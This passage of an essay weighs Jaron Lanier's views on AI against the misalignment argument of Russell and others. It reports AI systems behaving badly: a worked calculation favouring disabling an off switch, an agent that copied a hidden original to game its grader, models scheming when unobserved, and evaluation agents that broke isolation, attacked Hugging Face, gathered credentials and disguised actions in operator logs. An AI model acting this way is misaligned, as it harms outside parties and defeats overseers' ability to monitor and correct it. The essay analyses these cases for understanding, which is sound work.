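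The Boeing comparison works less well as a defence of the core technology, because Boeing's software was itself badly designed. In both crashes it acted on false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Honest salespeople and better manuals would not have been enough, and Boeing had to rewrite the software before American regulators let the 737 Max carry passengers again. A chatbot can have design faults too. A model that learned in training to agree with its raters will go on flattering users even if the company advertises it as a plain tool.

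The crashes are also a poor example of the danger of believing in machine minds, because Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals and many pilots did not know it was there. The case does show that people can come to harm when a company hides how much a machine is doing. Lanier could use it to argue for openness about AI without addressing whether AI is a creature.

The damage would also be harder to recognize than a plane crash, which leaves wreckage and a list of the dead, and which investigators study to find a cause. A gradual rise in paranoia would leave no such evidence, and many people would dispute that it had happened. If Lanier is right about the danger, governments will respond much more slowly than they did with Boeing.

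### Companions and addiction

In March 2023 Lanier still had some hope that chatbots would be better for people than feeds. He told the Guardian that somebody else controls what comes through a feed, while chatbot users have to ask for something and can get a different answer each time. He thought this gave them back a bit of choice and discernment. But two months later, speaking to UnHerd, he was already warning about chatbots sold as companions, and in March 2025 he devoted the *New Yorker* essay "Your A.I. Lover Will Change You" to them.

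The essay's concern extends beyond programs designed for romance. WORLD's *Falling in love with AI?*, a column by the Christian writer Brad Littlejohn, recounts that Lanier was thinking of the assistants that technology companies are building to book meetings, plan holidays and summarize email. Someone might spend hours a day with a cheerful helper that remembers everything and never disapproves. Lanier suggested that many people would come to depend on it emotionally, and that some would fall in love. "You'll be hiring tech-bro gigolos," he told them, meaning that they would really be falling for the staff of the companies that sell AI.

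That joke refers to different people from the ones Lanier usually identifies behind AI. When he argues for paying contributors, he means the writers and translators whose work went into a chatbot, but when he talks about AI companions, he means the managers and engineers who decide how they behave and profit from them. Both descriptions can be true, but the second matters more for manipulation. A novelist whose love scenes helped to train a model has no say in how it responds to a lonely user, and tracing the words back to her would not reveal why the company wanted the user to keep talking to it.

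The essay goes further than Lanier's view in 2014, when he doubted that letting software choose one's dates was any stupider than the way his own generation chose theirs. That software introduced people to each other, whereas an AI lover replaces the other person. Lanier now argues that if AI lovers become slightly normal, even people who never use one will live differently, presumably because their friends and possible partners will expect different things. He cites the geisha and courtesans who gave powerful men easy companionship, and says he can find no evidence that their societies became more humane or resilient. But he offers no evidence that they became less so, and courtesans were human beings with interests of their own, so the analogy raises a reasonable suspicion but proves very little.

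Lanier has since extended the complaint to the whole industry. 商傳媒's *傑倫·拉尼爾警告：矽谷AI恐陷成癮危機 重蹈社群媒體舊路* (2026), a Taiwanese article published on 2 November, reports that he accused AI companies of repeating the mistakes of social media, used the phrase "addicted to addiction", and urged them to look for chatbots that are not addictive. The outlet compiled the article from foreign press reports and does not say where he spoke, so the article is better evidence of his general position than of his exact words.

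Whether Lanier's account of social media also applies to chatbots depends partly on how chatbots make money. His account begins with a free service that sells influence over its users to somebody else. Many people pay for a chatbot by subscription, which makes the company less reliant on advertisers. The company still has a reason to encourage dependence, because people who feel they cannot do without a companion will keep paying for it. His argument about addiction can therefore apply even where his argument about selling influence does not. Chatbots may also create dependence in a different way. Szalavitz (2026), in *Having struggled with addiction, I’m staying away from AI chatbots*, contrasts social media, which captures attention, with chatbots, which can also exploit the feelings that bond people to each other.

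A chatbot that was not addictive would need a measure of success other than hours of use. A company that judges its product by hours will keep whatever changes make people stay longer, just as the companies running the feeds kept whatever got clicks. It could instead ask whether users finished what they came to do, or whether they were glad a month later that they had spent the time. But these things are harder to measure, and a company that chose them could lose customers to a rival with a more addictive chatbot.

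## The misalignment case, which does not depend on a conscious machine

Researchers who fear misalignment argue that a capable system pursuing a badly chosen objective can do great harm, whether or not it is conscious, alive or "really" intelligent. They start from mistakes like that of a company that judges its chatbot by hours of use, which are easy to measure, and ignores whether its users are better off. Lanier mainly criticizes the belief that AI is a new creature, and much of what he says against that belief doesn't address the misalignment argument.

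In the misalignment argument, "intelligence" means something close to competence. *Is AI a Myth* (2014), a post sympathetic to Lanier on the blog Utopia or Dystopia, includes one such definition in a reply to a reader: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The reply gives bee colonies and immune systems as examples of things that behave intelligently by that standard without being conscious. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a leading AI textbook, offers a more exact notion in *Defining Intelligence*. He describes the "bounded optimal program", the best possible program for a particular machine in a particular class of environments, given that the machine can do only so much computing before the world changes. Engineers can ask how close a program comes to this without asking whether it experiences anything.

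Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, objects that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) quotes Russell's answer from his book *Human Compatible* that a machine could exceed people in every dimension that matters. It might not even need to, since people control the fate of chimpanzees without beating them at every mental task.

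### Russell's answer to Lanier

The website Edge published Lanier's talk "The Myth of AI" in November 2014 and invited scientists to comment. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, took his title from the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell was answering the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had suggested that the gap between such a dismissal and the breakthrough lasts for centuries, but the story also applies to Lanier's argument. Lanier had said in the talk that fast progress in understanding the brain does not mean scientists are close to the goal, because nobody knows how far away it is. If nobody knows, nobody can be confident that the goal is distant either. Still, Russell picked a case in which the sceptic was wrong, and Lanier could point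 to AI researchers who had promised too much for several decades.

Russell conceded that the story proved nothing about AI. He thought a convincing argument for a real possibility of disaster was enough to justify concern. He agreed that many arguments for alarm were bad, including those that extrapolate from faster chips or expect a machine to wake up and turn evil. Lanier ridicules the same arguments. Russell feared instead that machines would become very good at making decisions to achieve objectives that people had specified wrongly.

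Lanier, for his part, conceded in the talk that a program "intrinsically has some kind of autonomy at the very least". According to Utopia or Dystopia, he told *Vanity Fair* that humanlike machines were likely by around 2100. He and Russell therefore did not disagree about whether such machines are possible in principle.

Four days after the talk appeared, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, replied with *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). It complained that some participants had misunderstood the standard case and had probably not read *Superintelligence*, the book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that had set off much of the debate. It also allowed that they might be answering arguments they had heard from other people. That last point is a fair description of Lanier, who was attacking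 a popular version of the case that is about machines taking over, and who did not discuss the problem of choosing an objective.

Russell put that problem in mathematical terms. Suppose the state of the world depends on *n* variables, and a system's objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*. A system that optimizes the objective will often push the other variables to extreme values, because the objective places no limit on them. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be terrible. Russell compares this to the stories of King Midas, the sorcerer's apprentice and the genie in the lamp, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

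Lanier also uses the genie, as a warning against picturing AI as a creature. In Russell's version, the trouble comes from the objective and how well the system maximizes it, so the trouble remains whether or not people think of AI that way.

### A worked illustration: a feed that maximizes attention

The figures in this illustration are invented. Let *x* be the share of inflammatory posts in a social media feed, from 0 to 1. The feed holds each user's attention for 30 + 40*x* minutes a day. The user's wellbeing is 10 − 15*x*, on a scale where zero is neutral. The company programs its software to maximize attention and does not include wellbeing in the objective.

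| Share of inflammatory posts (*x*) | Minutes of attention | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 40 | 6.25 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 60 | −1.25 |
| 1 | 70 | −5 |

Attention rises with *x*, so the optimum is *x* = 1, where users spend 70 minutes on the feed and their wellbeing is −5. A less capable program that reached only *x* = 0.3 would keep users on the feed for 42 minutes and leave their wellbeing at 5.5. The more capable program does more damage with the same objective, which is why these researchers worry about rising capability even when nobody has bad intentions.

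Adding wellbeing to the objective helps only if the company gives it enough weight. If the software maximizes attention plus *w* times wellbeing, the total is 30 + 10*w* + (40 − 15*w*)*x*, which still rises with *x* as long as *w* is below about 2.7. A company that sets *w* at 2 can truthfully say that its software takes account of wellbeing, but its users will get the same feed as before. The company could instead forbid the software to let wellbeing fall below zero. The software would then stop at *x* = 2/3, with about 57 minutes of attention and wellbeing at zero. Because the software would go right up to the limit, the company would have to know where to set it.

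Russell says only that variables will "often" go to extremes. If inflammatory posts bored people, the same software would choose *x* = 0, and users would be as well off as possible by luck. The omission does harm only if the missing variable conflicts with the objective and the system can change it. The illustration's straight lines also make the outcome look worse than it might be in practice. Real users would probably tire of constant outrage, so the feed that held the most attention would include some other posts.

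### Why many goals favour resources and staying switched on

The feed in the illustration does not plan ahead. A system that does raises a further problem, which Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro did most to analyze. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes a comment on Edge in which Russell credits both men. Their starting point is that very different goals require many of the same means. Money, computing power and information help with almost any task, and a machine that is switched off can't finish any task. Russell's usual example is a robot sent to fetch coffee. It has a reason to keep running even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off.

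Suppose a system has a 90 percent chance of completing its task if it keeps running, but there is a 20 percent chance that its operators will switch it off first. Its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent. If it could disable the switch, doing so would take a little time and leave it with an 89 percent chance of success. A program that ranks plans only by their chance of success will therefore rank disabling the switch higher. Nothing in the calculation is specific to coffee, so it gives the same answer for curing a disease or winning at chess.

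If resources and survival are useful for most goals, an AI system could seek them without wanting power for its own sake. This is also a reply to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long thought that people who fear a takeover are projecting human ambition onto machines. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), he says that what one wants and how to get it are logically independent questions, and cites David Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions. The independence of goals from intelligence seems to support him, since a very clever system need not want to dominate, but it also means that such a system may have no wish to be kind.

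The argument shows that certain plans would work well, but not that any particular system will find them or carry them out. A program that translates a sentence and stops has no plan that a shutdown could interrupt. The danger requires a system that looks ahead, represents the fact that people may switch it off and has some means of preventing them. Developers now build agents that work on long tasks, but only experiments can show whether those agents act to prevent a shutdown.

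### Social media as an example for both sides

In *Human Compatible*, Russell cites social media as a case of misalignment that has already happened. The companies wanted their software to choose items that users would click on. Russell argues that such software can earn more clicks by changing people until their choices are easier to predict, and he suggests that people with extreme political views are more predictable than others. Lanier's complaint about recommenders involves the same software, the same omitted variable and much the same damage. His scenario of a society that drives itself mad can be read as one instance of misalignment, the problem he sets aside.

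Russell's version needs more evidence than the illustration above because it requires the software to change users as well as respond to them. Training a program only to predict the next click doesn't reward it for making someone more predictable next month, but training it to increase clicks over several months does. A company also benefits from making users more predictable if it tests many versions of its feed and keeps whichever has the most active users at the end of the year, even if none of its programs is trained to predict beyond the next click. Outsiders rarely know enough about a company's methods to tell which of these happened.

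The example also supports only half of the misalignment case. It illustrates the danger of leaving something out of an objective, but no feed has ever resisted being switched off. Executives and shareholders kept the feeds running because the feeds made money. This part of the history fits Lanier's account better, since he blames the owners.

### Lanier's replies

Lanier could reply that people choose the objective and can change it. In "One Half a Manifesto", which the LessWrong post *It's like poetry, they rhyme* quotes, he agrees that technology will soon bring huge and sudden changes but says that whatever happens "will be the responsibility of individual people who do specific things". If engineers chose clicks as the objective, they can choose something else, and Lanier assumes this when he calls for less addictive chatbots.

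This is a good answer about feeds, and Russell would agree with it. But Midas also chose his objective, and his mistake was not seeing what it would do. To change an objective in time, people have to notice the harm, know what to ask for instead and still be able to make the change. They may manage all three with a feed, but the argument about shutdown concerns systems that might prevent people from making the change.

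Russell's own remedy is meant to guarantee that people can always make the change. In the podcast with Pinker, he traces the habit of taking objectives as given back to Aristotle, who observed that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. The habit persists in economics, statistics and control theory, where the engineer writes down an objective to minimize and the theory does not explain where it came from. Russell would rather build machines that are uncertain about what people want and treat an attempt to switch them off as information about what they want.

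To see why this might work, suppose a machine believes that its plan has a 90 percent chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 10 percent chance of being worth −20. Going ahead is worth 9 − 2 = 7 on average. If the user will switch the machine off whenever the plan is bad, leaving the off switch alone is worth 9, because the user prevents the loss. So the machine has a reason to leave the switch alone even though it is fairly sure of its plan. But if the user also stops three in ten good plans by mistake, leaving the switch alone is worth only 6.3, and the machine does better by ignoring the user. The machine also has no reason to leave the switch alone if it becomes certain that its plan is good.

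Alignment also poses a political difficulty. Russell wanted machines that are provably aligned with human values, but a reader commenting on *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem* objects that people's values are not provably aligned even with one another's. A proof might cover something narrower, such as whether a program can disable its off switch. Somebody would still have to decide whose wellbeing counts in the feed, and by how much, and Lanier wants people to argue openly about such questions.

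Lanier's other reply is that the hazard lies in what people connect software to. In 2014 he gave the example of an assassination drone, and claimed that even "an utterly random process" could cause the same harm if there were enough drones. The feed is a counterexample. If software picked *x* at random, with every value equally likely, average wellbeing would be 2.5. Software that maximizes attention on the same screens lowers it to −5. The software that directs a device can therefore matter as much as the device, particularly when the device is an ordinary screen that billions of people already own.

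Even so, Lanier is right that limiting what software can reach has a great practical advantage, because it works without anyone having to define human values. An agent with no access to a bank account cannot empty it, whatever its objective. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, Russell similarly compares AI safety to containment in nuclear fusion, which researchers treat as one of the main problems of their field. Lanier and Russell differ over whether access is the only thing that needs controlling. Lanier called work on the algorithm's autonomy "totally misdirected", which is hard to defend if people intend to give such systems wide access because it makes them useful.

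### Yudkowsky and Lanier in 2008

Six years before the exchange on Edge, Lanier recorded a conversation of about 84 minutes on the website Bloggingheads.tv with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that became MIRI and one of the earliest writers to warn of misalignment. *A Thoughtful Discussion Regarding The Specter Of Artificial Intelligence* (2008), a blog post, lists their topics, including whether people are machines, whether machines can be people, and Clippy, Microsoft's animated paper-clip assistant, as a pure expression of AI culture.

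*It’s like poetry, they rhyme* transcribes several minutes of a conversation between Lanier and Yudkowsky, from about a third of the way through. Yudkowsky asks Lanier whether he would have lost or gained something if someone arrived tomorrow and explained how consciousness works. Lanier calls the hypothetical absurd and says he doesn't think consciousness is a machine, then corrects himself: "to be precise, I don't know what it is". Yudkowsky asks how someone who doesn't know what it is can be confident that nobody could explain it to him. Lanier says this is like talking to a fundamentalist, because he himself is the one admitting ignorance. Yudkowsky replies that the religious position is to say "I don't know and you're not allowed to explain it to me".

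Both men made reasonable points. Lanier argued that experience is the one thing that cannot be an illusion, since having an illusion is already an experience, so it may need a different kind of explanation from everything else. Yudkowsky argued that not knowing how something works is no evidence that it can't be explained. But neither point affects whether a machine with the wrong objective would be dangerous, so Yudkowsky could be wrong about consciousness and still be right about the danger.

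Lanier mentioned that he had worked on software that recognizes faces better than he does, though he didn't suggest that it was conscious. (The post notes that he has difficulty recognizing faces.) He thus accepted that a program can outperform a person at a mental task without any inner life. The misalignment case requires only that this happen across many more tasks. When Lanier argued that humanism makes for better science than what he called the religion of AI, Yudkowsky said that he considered himself a humanist too. He later said that he wanted AI to cure AIDS and solve ageing, and first of all not to wipe out humanity.

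In *BHTV Jaron Lanier and Yudkowsky* (2008), Yudkowsky admitted that he had been too reluctant to interrupt and had ended up interviewing Lanier more than debating him. Many commenters found Lanier evasive, while a few thought Yudkowsky had lost. One offered a more useful explanation of Lanier's claim that it makes no difference whether a computer can be intelligent. The claim is plainly false if "intelligent" means competent, but the commenter thought Lanier was probably right if he meant "conscious", because engineers have little practical reason to worry about consciousness. Yudkowsky could have accepted that too. Another commenter thought Lanier was criticizing Yudkowsky's method rather than accusing him of any particular false belief. On this reading, Lanier's complaint was that anyone who reasons about a subject with so many unknowns will end up reasoning as religious people do, however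 careful each step is. That is a serious objection to detailed forecasts about future machines, but it has less force against arguments about the feed, where every step can be inspected.

### Predicting a system without crediting it with a mind

Yudkowsky's imaginary visitor was a "super Dennett", after the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that science can explain consciousness. Years earlier, Lanier had joked in *You Can't Argue with a Zombie* that Dennett was "obviously a zombie". Philosophers use the word for a being that behaves like a person but has no inner experience. Yet Dennett also had an idea that could have helped Lanier and Yudkowsky understand each other.

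Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do, and he often used a chess computer to explain them. Someone taking the physical stance would trace the voltages in its circuits. Someone taking the design stance would read the program and work out what it does at each step. Both methods are too slow for an opponent in a timed game, so a player takes the intentional stance. She assumes that the computer "wants" to win and "knows" the rules and the position, and she expects it to do what a sensible player with that aim and knowledge would do. She can predict its moves this way while believing that it is not conscious.

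This offers a middle position between Lanier and the people he criticizes. Saying that a feed is "trying" to hold a user's attention can be useful because it helps predict what the feed will do. For instance, if the company bans angry words, we should expect the feed to fill up with angry pictures. Lanier's view of the feed as a collaboration, simply what other users wrote, gives no reason to expect this. A chatbot's training text may well explain other behaviour, such as soap-opera outbursts, better than any goal does.

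The intentional stance can mislead people who infer more from it than prediction requires. Saying that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees does no harm, because nobody concludes that it has feelings. But a lonely user who hears that a chatbot wants to help may well conclude that it cares about him, and Lanier's warnings about companions concern that inference. Dennett went further than the middle position, holding that if the stance predicts a thing's behaviour reliably and in enough detail, the thing really does have beliefs, and there is nothing more to having them. Lanier would certainly reject that, but an engineer can use the stance to predict what an agent will do without accepting Dennett's account of belief.

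## Can a system built from human data act against the people who run it?

Dennett's intentional stance is worth taking towards an AI system only if the system behaves as if it were pursuing a goal. Lanier expects strange behaviour to be a remix of human writing, and in the USC Annenberg essay he concludes that "we are the sources of all AI does". Researchers who fear misalignment agree that the material came from people, but they think training can also produce a system that keeps working towards a result, changes its methods when one fails, and serves an aim nobody wrote down or wanted.

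Lanier's view, like the misalignment view, can predict that a system will act against the people who run it, because plenty of fiction is about machines that do so. The two views differ in what an investigator should find. If Lanier is right, strange behaviour should resemble some genre in the training text, change when developers change that text, and stop when the situation no longer fits the story. On the misalignment view, the behaviour should depend on what training rewarded and continue despite obstacles that no story mentions.

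### Whether a language model represents ideas

In 2023 Lanier also told UnHerd that the GPT programs "don't actually represent ideas" and that there is "no fundamental representation inside these things". He described their method as the dumb mathematics of combining words as they appeared, in order and in context. If this were true, it would weaken the misalignment case, because such a program would have nothing inside it from which to make a plan.

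Researchers can check this. Before it predicts a word, a language model turns the text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers that each change the numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers in the middle layers stand for. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer for general readers, reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had already traced hidden multi-step reasoning and the planning of rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at the company published a much larger study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

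The team calculated how a tiny change to the numbers in a middle layer would alter the numbers in the final layer, both at that point in the text and at every later point. This is the derivative ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ, where h_ℓ is the list of numbers at layer ℓ. They averaged it over a thousand texts to separate concepts the model is generally disposed to express from those that happen to affect its output in one passage. They call this average the Jacobian lens, and researchers can use it to translate the numbers in a middle layer into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce, now or later.

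One prompt read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" ranked high in the model's middle layers, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" in those layers, changing nothing else, the model's answer went from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping the hidden concept produced the answer that fit the new concept 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

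The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to check whether the numbers for "spider" already contained a trace of "eight". Swapping the hidden concept took effect earlier in the model's layers than swapping the answer, by about 17 percent of the model's depth, so the model was using "spider" before it had worked out "eight". They also located the hidden concepts by a second method that did not rely on the lens, and split each one into the part the lens can read and the remainder. The readable part was only about a tenth of the whole, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 percent of 90 questions, compared with 28 percent for the remainder.

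The technique often fails. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question, only 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer, and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Most failures came where the original concept had barely registered in the lens. The lens can identify only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and some of its readings make no sense.

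Even so, the successful swaps are hard to reconcile with Lanier's claim. A program that only joined words in the order people had used them would contain no separate item for "spider" that a researcher could replace, and nothing would make it answer 6 afterwards. It also wouldn't plan ahead, but Sonnet 4.5 does, at least in small ways. When it had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "night", the lens showed "fight" before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers changed "fight" to "light", the model also wrote "morning" instead of "coming" earlier in the line, to suit the new ending.

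Lanier's description fits the routine part of a model's work better. In another experiment, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Lanier was also speaking in 2023 about the models of that time, while these experiments used models from 2025. People supplied the fact that spiders have eight legs, and a collaboration among people can contain ideas, so he could give up the claim about representation and keep most of his thesis.

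None of this shows that a model has experiences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that, and say they studied a purely functional question, namely which information a model can report, reason with and use in different tasks. They compare this to the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory, where the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many specialized processes at once. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, according to its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

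Dehaene and Naccache are more open to machine consciousness than most. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they explain that, under their theory, being conscious of something is nothing more than having it enter the workspace, so a machine could in principle do it. They nevertheless advise caution about Claude, which has no body and no lasting memory of its own past, and whose network largely lacks the self-sustaining activity that continues in a resting brain. They also think the study did not fully demonstrate the sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace that marks conscious perception in people. Someone who rejects their theory can accept every measurement and still deny that anything is conscious, so the results do not refute Lanier's act of faith about inner experience.

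### What reinforcement learning adds to human text

Reinforcement learning is harder to fit into Lanier's picture of a mash-up, because the score determines which behaviours become common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained only to imitate human text tries a forbidden shortcut in 1 percent of its attempts at a task. The shortcut scores so well that each round of reinforcement learning doubles its odds. After seven rounds the model takes the shortcut 56 percent of the time, and after ten rounds 91 percent. The original 1 percent came from material people wrote, but training on the score added the other 90 percentage points.

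A program can learn such behaviour without any human text. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known program that played a boat-racing game and learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. It learned only from the game's points, so it was not remixing human writing.

OpenAI also describes a recent case in which a language model agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the testing set-up, obtained the original and copied it into its answer. This earned a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. In its chain of thought, the notes a model writes to itself as it works and which developers can read, the agent raised the possibility of a "grading integrity issue" and then dismissed it with "We just need solve. Fine."

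People chose the score, which matters for deciding who is responsible, but the cause of the agent's behaviour is still the reward and not the documents. Tracing the agent's output to its human sources, as Lanier recommends, would probably lead to programming manuals and forum posts about security, but it would not explain why the agent had come to copy the answer more often than it did the work.

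### Experiments on text and conduct

Text can still greatly change a model's behavior, sometimes in ways its trainers did not foresee. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the security flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The effect on unrelated questions disappeared when the researchers kept the code in the examples the same but had the user ask for insecure code for a computer security class.

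Both sides can use this result. Nobody had trained the model to talk about enslaving people, and a developer who checked only the code it wrote would have missed the change. Alignment researchers worry about this kind of surprise. But the harmless version with the same code suggests that the model picked up a character from the examples, someone who deceives the people he works for, and then produced what such a character might say. Researchers at OpenAI later found internal features behind the effect that also responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in the training text, which is close to what Lanier would predict.

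A second experiment supports him more directly. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch, varying how much of the text was about AI systems behaving well or badly. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often in written test scenarios. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned choices from 45 percent to 9 percent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. Lanier told UnHerd that his colleagues are living out the science fiction they grew up with, and it seems a model can also pick up habits from stories about AI. But the models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters, and choosing an option in a written scenario is much easier than carrying out a long plan.

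Gurnee and colleagues found another way that text can influence a model's behavior. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write a short ethical reflection if someone interrupted its work and asked for one, then tested it without interrupting. In one test, they put the model in the middle of a job where an agent had planted a fake software bug, and asked it for a progress report. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they suppressed the ethical concepts that this training had added to the model's middle layers, the score rose back to 0.22. Lanier is right that the choice of text can make a model behave better, but here the training worked through the internal representations he said did not exist.

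Developers have also tried to train deception out of models. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They tested models for covert actions, such as hiding or distorting information that a user or operator would want. OpenAI's model o3 took such actions in 13 percent of cases across 26 kinds of test. After the researchers trained it to reason from written principles against covert behaviour, the rate fell to 0.4 percent. The same training reduced the rate in a smaller model, o4-mini, from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent.

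Those are large reductions, but the trained models' reasoning also mentioned more often that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness lowered the rate of covert action. Some of the improvement may therefore vanish outside a test. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar problem when they examined a model's internal representations. In some safety tests the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers suppressed those concepts, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that were otherwise hidden.

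### If the model is only playing a part

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds give a more careful version of Lanier's soap-opera explanation. They suggest describing a chatbot as playing a character. The developer's instructions and the conversation so far set the character, and the model continues as that character plausibly would. A chatbot may plead not to be switched off because machines in stories often do, so its pleading need not mean that it fears anything.

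They do not find this reassuring, because a user tricked into sending real money to a real bank account will not be much consoled to learn that the program was only playing a part. It matters whether the program can do more than talk. A model playing a burglar in a story only writes about a burglary, but it may commit one if it has access to a computer network.

The role-play account would be most useful if it helped people predict when harm will occur, and this may be testable. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 play 40 characters, including a cynic and a demon. As it began its replies in character, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high in the lens, but they did not when it answered as its usual self. They also did not appear in the same way in an earlier version of the model that had learned only to continue text. An investigator could look for these signs when an agent misbehaves.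 If they are present, the agent is probably treating the episode as fiction; otherwise, the misconduct is more likely to come from the character the developers trained it to be.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was real and affected another company's computers. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws, using a set of 898 problems called ExploitGym. It ran tens of thousands of agents with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, but some exchanged messages through a shared software service and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. By 19 July agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. An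 internal research model that OpenAI had never meant to release did most of this, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' records. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files between them. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

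According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the program that would score their answers. Mistakes in the test set had left many of the agents with problems that could not be solved. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any problem without doing the work. But they had read a public description of the test and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

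The remix view explains some of this. Agents called themselves a "swarm" or "collective", and one that found the board wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". The models probably got their vocabulary and many of their techniques from the large body of human writing about hackers who share their discoveries and machines that join forces. But that writing does not explain why hundreds of agents spent days on one detail of a scoring program, or why agents built a new message board by a different method after OpenAI had unknowingly wiped an earlier one.

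The intentional stance does better, because an observer who asked what would help an agent pass the test, given its mistaken view of the scoring, could have predicted that it would be interested in anything that might reveal how the scoring worked. Shalizi's claim that language models lack even the goals of a thermostat is hard to maintain for these agents. He could say that the goal belongs to the model, software and test together, but that distinction would have made little difference to the people at Hugging Face.

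The agents' behavior also supported part of the argument that different goals call for the same means. OpenAI found that some stopped working on their own problems and began to collect access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. The argument also suggests that an agent will try to keep itself running, but METR describes agents that risked or ruined their own chance of success in experiments that could help the others, and some of them crashed as a result. Even so, a group like this might be harder to stop than any one member.

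There is no sign that the agents wished anyone harm. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the agents' notes show that they recognized the limits of their task. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and weighed that against reaching its goal. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined in. At least one other agent judged the activity malicious and refused.

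Some agents also disguised their actions in the records that their operators depend on. In METR's sample of about 1,300 transcripts, agents showed an interest in tampering with the records in at least a fifth, and successfully disguised actions in about 7 percent. All the disguised actions that investigators found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. This is less alarming than a plot against OpenAI's staff, but it is still a problem for them because they use the same transcripts to find out what their agents have done.

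### Human failure or misalignment?

Newport blamed the attack on negligence, and plenty of evidence supports him. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. OpenAI says in its technical report that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage and a security investigation in early July, the company fixed the flaws it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the attack began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

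The design of the test made things worse. It included 198 problems, out of 898, that no model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the problems that agents discussed on the board came from that group. OpenAI also let some agents work far longer than its commercial products do, and those agents were more likely to join the board. These decisions all belong to what Lanier calls the "surrounding material", and they fit the pattern of his Boeing example.

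These failures explain why the agents could get out and why nobody stopped them sooner, but not why they tried to get out instead of reporting that a problem had no solution. OpenAI points to training to explain the attempts. Its records showed that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the computer system had become more common over one of the training runs behind the research model, and that some of them had earned rewards. Information sharing between agents that were supposed to be separate had also become more serious. The company suspects that this sharing grew out of legitimate training in teamwork. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security.

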